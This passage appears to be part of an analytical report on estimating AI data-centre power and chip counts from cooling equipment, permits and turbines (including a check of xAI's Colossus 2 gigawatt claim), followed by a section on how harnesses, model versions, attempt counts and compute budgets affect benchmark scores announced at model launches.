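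Backup generators provide another check. Data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, so the number and size of the engines are often public. NDEE lists 34 larger engines and 7 smaller ones for the first Omaha building and gives how fast each burns fuel. If the engines turn 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, which is typical for large diesels, they can supply about 120 MW. That is enough for a 95 MW building but not for one that needs 210 MW of cooling.

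Generators aren't always a good guide to a site's power use, because some owners install far less backup power than the site uses. Epoch finds this increasingly common at the largest AI data centres.

Permits can also cover equipment years before it is installed. In 2023 Nebraska approved 176 main generators for the Omaha site, but the 2025 document covers only the 81 that Google had installed. An estimate of the site's backup power based on the earlier permit would have been more than twice too high. The same records can show what may be built next. *Westwood Solutions LLC*, a July 2026 public notice from the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment, proposes allowing another 24 cooling towers and 76 main generators. At seven towers per building, that is enough cooling for three more buildings, but Epoch forecasts only two more by 2028.

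### From power to chips

If analysts know how many chips a building has, they can calculate its power without looking at the cooling:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The 1.14 is the ratio of IT power to server power. Epoch trusts this calculation more than the cooling model, but companies seldom publish the number of chips. Usually Epoch has to work backwards from the power:

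Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × 1.14)

The server overhead, the ratio of server power to chip power, is 1.53 for Nvidia's GB200 systems. Where Epoch lacks specifications for another company's servers, it uses 1.74, the product of 1.53 and 1.14. Finally, Epoch converts the chips to H100-equivalents based on their peak 8-bit speed.

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, shows how well the two directions agree. Epoch puts 50,000 GB200 GPUs in each of its eight buildings, and Nvidia rates each GPU at up to 1,200 watts:

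50,000 × 1,200 W × 1.53 × 1.14 = 105 MW of IT power

Multiplying by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 147 MW for the whole building. Epoch had six sources for this figure, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some were direct reports of the power capacity, and others were estimates based on the cooling equipment and the chips. Epoch chose 147 MW, near the bottom of the range, as the most trustworthy and consistent value. A low figure is reasonable because builders usually install more electrical and cooling equipment than the computers need.

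Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* quotes an executive at Oracle, which owns the chips, telling investors in September 2026 that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a combined 618 MW. That is 103 MW per building, within 2% of the calculation above. The agreement provides only limited support, because Crusoe, the campus's developer, had already reported the same figure per building, and Epoch had used Crusoe's information. Oracle also didn't say which kind of power it meant. Epoch takes it to be IT power, which fits the known number of chips. If Oracle meant facility power, the campus would have room for about 30% fewer chips.

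50,000 GPUs come to about 126,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly 2.5 per GPU. Epoch's entry lists 127,000 for each building and just over a million for the campus.

Abilene is an easy case because the type of chip is public. When it isn't, Epoch looks at which chips the owner was buying at the time and assumes that they went into service a quarter after the sale. An error at this step matters much more than a miscounted fan. Epoch's figures for Omaha show how much the compute can vary between buildings with the same power:

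| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

Epoch expects the fifth building to have ten times the computing capacity of the first, entirely because Google would fill it with newer chips. If Google refitted the first building with those chips, the cooling towers might look the same.

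Computing capacity per megawatt also depends on who made the chips. Huawei's Horinger site has 170 MW of IT power and an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. The first two buildings at Abilene have 206 MW and 255,000 H100-equivalents, about two and a half times as much computing capacity per megawatt. Horinger also has empty racks, so Epoch multiplies the site's chip capacity by the reported share of racks in use in the area, about 76%, which satellite images could not have shown.

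### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch compared its cooling model's estimates with other evidence about the same sites, such as a known number of chips, and the estimates fell between 77% and 118% of the reference values. However, Epoch had adjusted the model after seeing the reference data, and its largest error was greater before the adjustment. The model will therefore probably be less accurate on new sites than this range suggests.

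More cautiously, an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so if Epoch estimates 100 MW, the true figure is probably between 71 and 140 MW. Cooling capacity estimated from product specifications could be off by up to a factor of two, because the same unit removes more heat when its fans run faster. Epoch hasn't seen errors that large in practice. It describes its estimates as near-perfect in the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity, but if Omaha is one of them, the confusion over the 14 towers weakens that evidence.

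These margins hold only if the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers, which remove far more heat for their size than air-cooled equipment, so its model estimated 1.5 GW for one building. Epoch realised that this was unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists the building at 369 MW of IT power, or about 440 MW with cooling and other overheads at the usual ratio for cloud companies. This mistake was easy to catch because the estimate was so high, but one that only doubled the estimate for a building could go unnoticed.

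Forecasts for the same site have changed too. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW across four buildings by late 2027, but cautioned that this was more speculative than Epoch's other estimates. Microsoft has since prepared part of the land for nine buildings under a new design. Epoch's current forecast is 2.26 GW of IT power in mid-2028, or about 2.7 GW for the whole facility.

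Epoch AI's forecasts have been more accurate over shorter periods. In November 2025, it forecast that Fairwater's first phase would open in March 2026, and Microsoft announced the opening on 16 April. Epoch also expected Abilene to pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. By September the site had six buildings in service, which is about 0.9 GW at 147 MW each. It probably passed 1 GW around November, when Epoch estimates that the last two buildings opened.

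The cooling model does not work for some buildings. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building, but for now it has to estimate such sites from other evidence.

Epoch AI's database also leaves out sites that Epoch hasn't found or doesn't try to cover. When the database opened in November 2025, it had 13 sites and about 15% of the chips that manufacturers had delivered. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% in September 2026, with 86 sites, and the database had 99 sites by late November. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that the database included 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%.

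The missing half is probably spread across many sites rather than hidden in a few huge ones, because Epoch mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and those that will stay below about 100 MW. Many small data centres together can hold a lot of chips. Epoch also has better access to records in the United States than elsewhere, since many countries don't put permits online. A company's absence from the database therefore doesn't show that it lacks computing power.

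### Other investigators' methods

Power plants can be easier to count than cooling units. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI ran gas turbines beside Colossus, its first large data centre. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the company had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July local authorities approved 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines.

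The same study estimated the capacity of a third substation, under construction at Colossus, from its area. The local utility had stated that another substation covering about the same area would supply 150 MW, so the study inferred 150 MW for the third as well. The utility's announcement gave the same figure. Epoch's estimates for the site, based on its cooling equipment, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW, so a single document from the utility was more useful here than a careful count of fans.

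*The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* uses a January 2026 permit application to examine a Texas campus that would run without a grid connection. The application lists 20 turbines with a combined capacity of 933 MW and 173 diesel backup generators with a combined capacity of 519 MW. Estimating the campus's power demand from the backup generators would give little more than half the turbine figure. But the turbine figure may be too high, because a site without a grid connection needs spare turbines to cover breakdowns and maintenance.

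Thermal cameras could show whether equipment is giving off heat, which an ordinary photograph can't. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images and video from drones to see whether a site is running and what kind of cooling it has. Satellites are starting to offer thermal images too. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2 in March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this should be enough to pick out heat from buildings, chillers and substations, but it treats the method as a subject for future research.

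SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells a satellite-based model to companies that want forecasts of construction and energy use. Its ranking of the largest sites differs from Epoch's, partly because the two group buildings differently. *Data Centers 2026* reports that SemiAnalysis puts two clusters of Google campuses at the top, one around Omaha and the other around Columbus, Ohio. The Columbus cluster has more than 1 GW of capacity, but only about half is for AI. Epoch counts only AI chips. It normally treats buildings as one data centre if they are less than 10 km apart, so it lists Omaha and Council Bluffs separately. Before comparing two figures for "the largest data centre", a reader has to find out which buildings each one includes.

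Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing power, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking its spread because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to extract. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The person who wrote that reply had worked on Epoch's database, so it isn't a fully independent endorsement. The Omaha figures suggest that each side is partly right. Images and permits together give quite a good estimate of a building's power, but estimating the number of chips depends on knowing what the owner bought.

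Users of these estimates need different levels of accuracy. Residents of Memphis needed only a count of turbines to show that xAI had exceeded its permits. A government planning its electricity supply can work with a figure that is off by 40%, although it should also know that AI data centres typically use only 60 to 80% of their capacity on average. Epoch AI says its research, which covers much more than data centres, is cited by the British government and Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using satellite images to verify international agreements on AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear safeguards. Verification would be harder if an agreement limited computing power, because a country could replace old chips with new ones without any change visible from above.

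### What images can't show

An image of a data centre doesn't show who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) reported that xAI had agreed to rent the whole of Colossus to Anthropic. The deal moved about 300,000 H100-equivalents from one frontier developer to another without new construction. Contracts and company announcements are the best evidence of such deals, but many deals are secret. Epoch marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as "speculative", although it is confident that Google owns the chips.

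An image also cannot show what the chips are doing. Moving fans and rising vapour show that a building is producing heat, but chips produce heat whether they are training a model, answering users' questions or choosing advertisements. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers. Epoch estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A large AI data centre may therefore not be used to train frontier models at all.

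Even at a site that trains a model, some of the buildings may be doing other work, and they may not share a network. Construction photographs sometimes show the planned rack layout, but they don't show how the owner will connect the chips. Multiplying a site's total capacity by a few months gives the most computation it could have done in that time, which may be far more than any one model received.

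Construction dates can still help narrow down when a training run began and how long it lasted. GPT-6 Astra's pretraining used more than 100,000 GPUs, presumably at Abilene, where the first two buildings together hold about 100,000. Epoch estimates that the second building became fully operational in late December 2025, so a run of that size is unlikely to have begun much earlier. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, which leaves little more than eight months for the run. If it needed a third building, it probably couldn't have reached full size until about May, and would have had less than four months at that size.

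## A worked check: xAI's gigawatt cluster

In January 2026 Elon Musk said that xAI had started up the world's first gigawatt training cluster, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Two days later Epoch AI replied that the site had less than a third of the cooling it would need. SpaceX took over xAI in February and soon had to describe the cluster to investors in a prospectus. That prospectus, later satellite images and a lawsuit over gas turbines are now enough to settle most of the dispute.

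### What Musk announced

Reports give different dates for Musk's announcement. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) says Monday 19 January, but the copy of his post in the same article is dated 17 January. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* covered the announcement by the 18th, so the 17th must be right. The 19th is the date of Epoch AI's reply. Musk's post therefore came just four days after a satellite image of the site.

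Musk wrote that Colossus 2 "is now operational" and added, "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world. Upgrades to 1.5GW in April." He didn't specify in the post whether the gigawatt refers to the servers, all the computing equipment or the whole facility. Komersant took it to mean power consumption.

The post doesn't give a number of chips either. The 550,000 in many press reports comes from a mid-2025 post, quoted in TweakTown's *Elon Musk*, in which Musk wrote that "the first batch of 550k GB200s & GB300s" would start going online within weeks. That could mean a first batch of 550,000 chips or the first part of an order for 550,000, but either way it was a plan. Later articles, including Saleem's *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its Mish Mash of GPUs* (2026), treat it as a count of installed chips. The clusters in SpaceX's June 2026 filing add up to about 440,000 chips, half of them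 in a phase that wasn't yet fully operational.

### Chips, power and cooling in January

That filing, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is a draft of its prospectus. It gives the first cluster at Colossus 2 as about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 MW of "compute power":

210 MW ÷ 110,000 = 1.9 kW per chip

The glossary has no entry for "compute power". Epoch AI takes the term to mean server power in *Colossus 2*, its database entry for the site. The arithmetic supports this reading, since 1.9 kW per GB200 is closer to the 1.84 kW that Epoch's usual ratios give for the server alone than to the 2.09 kW they give for all the IT equipment. Multiplying 210 MW by 1.14, the ratio of IT power to server power, gives 239 MW of IT power for the first cluster.

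At the same rate, 550,000 chips would need:

550,000 × 1.91 kW × 1.14 = 1.2 GW of IT power

Epoch AI estimated that the site had about 350 MW of cooling in January, enough for roughly 160,000 chips. According to 3DTested, Epoch allowed for cooling equipment removing more heat in cold air, and concluded that 550,000 chips couldn't run at full power even in winter. Ordinary errors in the method couldn't explain the gap either, since even twice the estimated capacity would be only 700 MW.

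The same kind of evidence had already worked well at this site. In September 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou) counted 119 cooling units, put their capacity at roughly 200 MW and concluded that this was enough for about 110,000 GB200s. SpaceX gave the same number of chips eight months later.

### The site's growth after January

Epoch AI's picture of the site on 13 January, four days before the post, shows a new row of large cooling fans almost finished and two more apparently under construction. Epoch AI kept its October estimate of 239 MW of IT power. The extra cooling was probably for the second cluster, which SpaceX describes as 110,000 GB300 chips and 220 MW. By 6 April the first row of fans was working, and Epoch AI raised its estimate to 490 MW. By 15 June the estimate was 946 MW.

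These estimates depend partly on the company's own figures. Adding up SpaceX's figures for the two clusters and the next phase gives 210 + 220 + 400 = 830 MW, and multiplying by 1.14 gives the 946 MW figure. Epoch AI also made a more independent check by estimating how much IT power the site's equipment could support in June. It got about 850 MW from the cooling and about 900 MW from the gas turbines. Both are slightly low but well within the method's normal error.

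In its 1 June filing, SpaceX listed the last 400 MW as expected but not yet online. Its quarterly results support Epoch's view that the chips arrived in time. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company's total compute capacity was 1.4 GW, up from the 1.0 GW SpaceX had given for the end of March, and this 400 MW increase matches the planned phase.

Musk's forecast for April was much too early for Colossus 2 on its own. In the August version of its entry, Epoch AI projected that the site would reach 1.5 GW of IT power in February 2027, when a third building should be complete.

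### Counting the turbines

Colossus 2 has no connection to the public grid, so its power supply offers another check. Gas turbines at a former power station in Southaven, just across the Mississippi border, supply the electricity. How many turbines there were in spring 2026 depends on the source:

| Source of the count | Turbines | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign groups' lawsuit, April | 33 | 0.7 GW |
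| Mississippi's environmental regulator, after the lawsuit | 46 | 1.0 GW |
| Satellite images, mid-May | 59 | 1.3 GW |

All three counts appear in Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, and the last is Cleanview's own. Cleanview estimates that the 59 turbines have a capacity of 1.3 GW, or an average of 22 MW each. The other two capacities in the table are the lower counts multiplied by that average. Whether the site could generate a gigawatt therefore depends on which count is right.

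The campaign groups had the most to gain from a high number, yet theirs was the lowest, so they were probably using old information. The gap between 46 and 59 is harder to explain. Some turbines may have arrived after the regulator's count, and a satellite image can include unconnected turbines. Cleanview's own timeline doesn't resolve the difference, because it lists 27 turbines in late 2025 and 19 more between March and May, for a total of 46.

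As at Google's Omaha site, the permit didn't show what equipment was in place. In March the regulator approved 41 permanent generators with a combined capacity of about 1.2 GW, but xAI hadn't installed any of them by mid-May.

The disagreement hardly matters for January. Cleanview puts the 27 turbines of late 2025 at 495 MW and lists no more arriving until March. Batteries at the site could cover short peaks, but they couldn't continuously supply the missing half gigawatt. Colossus 2 therefore lacked both the cooling and the electricity for a gigawatt when Musk made the announcement.

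### Which gigawatt, and when

Musk's claim is easiest to defend if the gigawatt included xAI's older site, Colossus 1. SpaceX describes the Colossus 2 data centres as "part of our coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", and says that Colossus 1 and 2 "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power".

Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. In 2024, xAI brought its first 100,000 H100s online there in 122 days, and by July 2025 the site had about 230,000 chips: 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates its IT power at 340 MW. Later evidence has supported Musk's chip counts for this site. When Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site in May 2026, it said the site had more than 220,000 GPUs.

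The table applies Epoch AI's figures to the different meanings of "gigawatt". In the table, facility power is 1.4 times IT power, as at Abilene. The last column is a rough calculation from Epoch's 27 November update, which put Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. The calculation assumes that the new chips use as much power per unit of computing speed as the old ones.

| Power in GW | 13 January | 6 April | 15 June | 27 November |
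|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, servers | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| Colossus 2, IT power | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| Colossus 2, whole facility | 0.33 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 1.76 |
| Both sites, servers | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 1.40 |
| Both sites, IT power | 0.58 | 0.83 | 1.29 | 1.59 |
| Both sites, whole facility | 0.81 | 1.16 | 1.80 | 2.23 |

For Colossus 2 alone, the claim was false in January on any measure of the power in use. Even if the second cluster had already been complete, the whole facility would have needed only 0.69 GW. Its facility power passed a gigawatt between April and mid-June, which fits the forecast in Epoch AI's January reply that it would do so by May. Its IT power and server power, which are stricter measures, passed a gigawatt between mid-June and late November.

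Musk's claim was nearly true of both sites together when he made it. The table gives 0.81 GW of facility power in January. If xAI was already running as many new chips at Colossus 2 as 350 MW of cooling allowed, the total would have been about 0.97 GW, which nobody outside the company could distinguish from a gigawatt.

SpaceX's own measure, "Nameplate Compute Draw", gives a similar result a little later. It is the number of GPUs installed multiplied by the full power each one draws, and SpaceX put it at 1.0 GW for 31 March. It leaves out cooling and other overheads, so the comparable figures for early April are the 0.73 GW of server power or the 0.83 GW of IT power for both sites. Some of the difference may come from chips that xAI had installed but not yet started, since SpaceX states that the measure doesn't represent actual consumption. A nameplate figure can also miss a temporary loss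 of capacity. In autumn 2025, while xAI was replacing the cooling equipment at Colossus 1, Epoch AI lowered its estimate for that site from 340 to 268 MW for about two months, although the chips were presumably still there.

Defending the claim by counting both sites has two weaknesses. Musk's post named only Colossus 2, and counting both sites makes it unclear whether xAI was first. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues set Google aside when they called Colossus 1 the largest single cluster in operation, because Google trains models across several data centres. If xAI can add up two sites, Google can add up its own. The claim to be first is stronger for a single site. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt before its rivals at Amazon and OpenAI, and Colossus 2 did so about five months before OpenAI's site at Abilene.

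SpaceX's glossary allows an even looser reading, because it defines "gigawatt-scale" as "designed to generate, transmit, or consume approximately one gigawatt or more" of power. Under that definition, Colossus 2 could have qualified before xAI switched on any chips. The prospectus's claim to the first "gigawatt-scale" cluster is therefore easier to defend than Musk's claim in his post that the cluster was already operational and would grow from one gigawatt to 1.5.

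Meeting the promise of 1.5 GW in April requires even more generous assumptions. In the table, the two sites total 1.16 GW of facility power. The total reaches roughly 1.4 to 1.6 GW only if one takes SpaceX's nameplate gigawatt and adds the overheads it leaves out.

### The September figures

In September 2026 Musk said that SpaceX would connect another 660,000 GB300 chips at Colossus 2, in a new block named Minihard, according to *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска* (Jin, 2026). *660.000 neue GPUs bis Jahresende* (Gerke) gives the end of the year as the deadline, and *IA : Elon Musk l'annonce* (Rahmoune, 2026) describes the plan as doubling the site's GPUs. Adding 660,000 chips to June's 440,000 would bring the total to 1.1 million, two and a half times as many.

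SpaceX's figures for the second cluster imply 2 kW per GB300, so the new chips would need about 1.3 GW for their servers, or 1.5 GW of IT power, more than the whole site had in June. Epoch AI's November estimate of 1.475 million H100-equivalents corresponds to roughly 580,000 chips, about 140,000 more than in June. Even if all 140,000 belong to the new order, SpaceX would have had to install another 520,000 in the last five weeks of the year. On Epoch's figures, the site passed 550,000 chips in 2026, but by then Musk had switched to a target twice as large.

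The company's wider plans have grown just as fast. In August Musk said total capacity would be closer to 10 GW than 5 GW by the end of 2027 (The Decoder, *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*). By November the plan was about 13 GW, according to Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) in *Elon Is Doing It Again*. They think the plan is possible and have identified more than 9 GW of capacity, of which 3.6 GW was under construction.

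### Who uses the chips

A gigawatt cluster may divide its power among several training runs. On 8 April Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, from an image generator to a language model with ten trillion parameters, according to Basenor's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* (2026). Epoch AI's figures for that week imply about 220,000 chips.

A reader in January who assumed that the next Grok model would train on 550,000 chips for 90 days, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, would have estimated its training compute at 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With 220,000 chips, the estimate falls to 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If those chips were split equally among the seven models, each would get 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost 18 times less than the first estimate. xAI hasn't published how it divided the chips, but the largest model presumably got more than an equal share.

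A month later, other companies began renting the chips. Willison (2026) quotes the original May version of the prospectus, which states that Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2 and that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, through May 2029, for capacity at both sites. Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, but that version doesn't give its share of Colossus 2. With Colossus 1 rented out, the two sites did not form a single cluster for training Grok, even if they had in January.

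Reflection, another AI developer, began renting GB300s at Colossus 2 in July for $150 million a month, as Saleem reported. Bavto (2026) lists a contract under which Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, starting in October 2026. At Google's price per chip, Reflection's payments would cover about 18,000 GPUs, roughly 3% of the site in November. The same calculation fails for Anthropic. It gives about 150,000 GPUs, but Colossus 1 alone has more than 220,000, which are mostly older and presumably cheaper.

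In its November update, Epoch AI named four users of Colossus 2: Anthropic, Reflection, SpaceXAI and Cursor, a coding tool whose maker SpaceX agreed to buy. Financial results confirm that renting out computers has become a large part of the business of SpaceX's AI division. Cloud contracts brought in $1.6 billion of the division's $2.56 billion in second-quarter revenue, SiliconANGLE reported. Revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, helped by computing leases (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

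None of this shows what share of Colossus 2 still trains Grok. That share could change quickly, since either side can end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice.

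## Checking the capability claims made at a model's release

The evidence for a model's capabilities on launch day is mostly a table of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for marking them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (puzzle games) and 100% on ExploitBench (cybersecurity). Such scores depend on the version of the model, the software and instructions around it, the number of attempts, the amount of computing used for each answer, who ran the test, and whether the questions appeared in the model's training data. Any one of these factors can change a score by more than the gap between rival models.

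### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. At each turn it receives a grid of coloured cells and chooses an action. The score compares the number of actions with a human baseline, so a model that finishes every level but wastes actions gets less than 100%. The instructions omit this, so a model has no particular reason to use fewer actions.

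GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored both 100% and 70.3% on this test. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, attributes the difference to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls its tools and memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses that the foundation behind the benchmark now uses. In the Standard harness, every model gets the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for long tasks, which keep the model's private reasoning from turn to turn and condense the conversation when it gets too long, a step known as compaction.

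| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the Standard score and trails it by two with the adapter. Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which doesn't label the harness, but a figure so far above its Standard score must be from the adapter. In the same table, the scores of OpenAI's models rise from 7.8% in July to nearly 100% in September. The July score came from a harness that discarded the model's reasoning. Without the adapter, the rise is still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

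OpenAI argued against the plain harness before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, and 38.3% with only a sixth as much output once OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game again. OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex use both settings, and that its models train with them.

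ARC Prize answers that a shared minimal interface lets readers compare developers, and that a future AGI should need nothing more. Its co-founder François Chollet was more conciliatory. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

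A company that plans to build on GPT-6.2 Astra will get the adapter's features, so the 100% score is closer to the performance it is buying. The Standard score is better for comparing developers, though it penalises a model that has learned to rely on its saved reasoning. The adapter scores are of little use for ranking models, because four models score above 97%. GPT-6 Astra's adapter scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% across six settings for how long it thinks, a wider spread than the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

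The harness can affect the explanation for a model's failures as well as its score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the most common failure was noticing what a button did but misunderstanding the game as a whole. OpenAI's experiment suggests that some of these failures, at least in OpenAI's models, came from lost memory rather than the weak reasoning they seem to show.

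Custom software can raise scores further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan moves. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games. The team reported this score itself, and for any game that scored below 80, it ran a second attempt at a higher setting and kept the better score. Chollet's rule would presumably exclude a harness like this.

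Readers also have to check which questions the model answered. The Decoder compared OpenAI's 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the first figure is for the public games and the second is for a set that ARC Prize doesn't publish. The unpublished games seem to be harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the unpublished one in the same harness. OpenAI may have been ahead, but we can't tell from scores on different sets.

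### Which version took the test

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a public ranking in which people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The model in the ranking was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

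LMArena complained that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it tightened its own rules. It also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head votes, which showed that the experimental version tended to write long, chatty answers with plenty of emojis. Meta replied that it tries out many custom variants. Its announcement had mentioned the experimental version, so Meta didn't hide the substitution, but it advertised a rank that the released model couldn't reach.

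Versions can change without any such plan. Early users praised GPT-6.2 Astra, but many customers later complained that it stopped in the middle of long tasks to ask odd questions. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), an OpenAI employee attributed part of the difference to changes the company made in the last days before launch. Some early users had tried the model before those changes, and nobody repeated the tests afterwards. Who gets early access also matters. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, objected that enthusiasts got early access to that model and sceptics did not.

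### How many attempts

xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025 with a chart of scores on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Grok 3's bar reached 93%, and the bar for OpenAI's o3-mini-high stood at about 87%. But Grok 3 had answered every question 64 times and submitted its most common answer, a method called cons@64, while o3-mini-high had answered once. On a single attempt Grok 3 scored lower than o3-mini-high.

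An OpenAI employee accused xAI of deceiving people. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had drawn its own charts the same way. It had, although those charts compared OpenAI's models with one another. xAI had also shaded the part of each bar that came from the extra attempts. But the chart had no 64-attempt score for o3-mini-high, so it couldn't support a claim that Grok 3 was better.

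Attempt counts matter so much because the marking rule changes with them. Suppose a model gets a certain question right 40% of the time.

| Rule | Chance of a correct mark |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 40% |
| Any of four attempts is right | 87% |
| Most common of 64 answers, when its wrong answers are all different | Almost 100% |
| Most common of 64 answers, when its wrong answers are all the same | About 5% |

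Voting among a model's answers removes careless slips, but it makes a mistake the model usually makes even more likely to be the final answer. The "any of four" rule is more generous because it gives credit for one correct attempt, even though in practice somebody has to know which attempt that was. The rule makes sense for an attacker who needs one working exploit or a programmer with an automatic test, but much less sense for a patient asking about a drug.

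Willison quotes a score of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, which solved 99.2% of the tasks in a test of taking software apart "within four attempts". A reader can work out a lower limit for the model's success rate on a single attempt. It failed all four times on 0.8% of tasks, and the fourth root of 0.008 is 0.30. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the model failed 30% of single attempts and succeeded on 70%. If some tasks were harder than others, its single-attempt success rate was higher than 70%.

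### How much computing per answer

One way to use more compute on a problem is to have the model make more attempts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024) compared two settings of OpenAI's o3 on an earlier puzzle test. o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took 172 times as much compute. News reports mostly led with the higher score.

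Developers now also sell "effort" levels, which control how long a model reasons before it acts. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. Maximum effort was also the cheapest level, costing about $26,000 for the whole test compared with $38,000 for low effort, presumably because a model that reasons longer makes fewer useless moves. In the adapter, effort made almost no difference to the score.

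Running a model at higher effort costs more on most tests. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, scored Fable 5.2 at 65 on its index, at $26.50 per task, and GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, at $4 per task. Those figures make Astra 6.6 times cheaper, though the press reported eight. Fable leads only at its highest effort setting. One level down, it ties with Astra at 62, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

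Cost limits can also keep a result off a leaderboard. According to a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Every GPT-6 Astra run cost more than $17,000.

### Who ran the test, and what they could see

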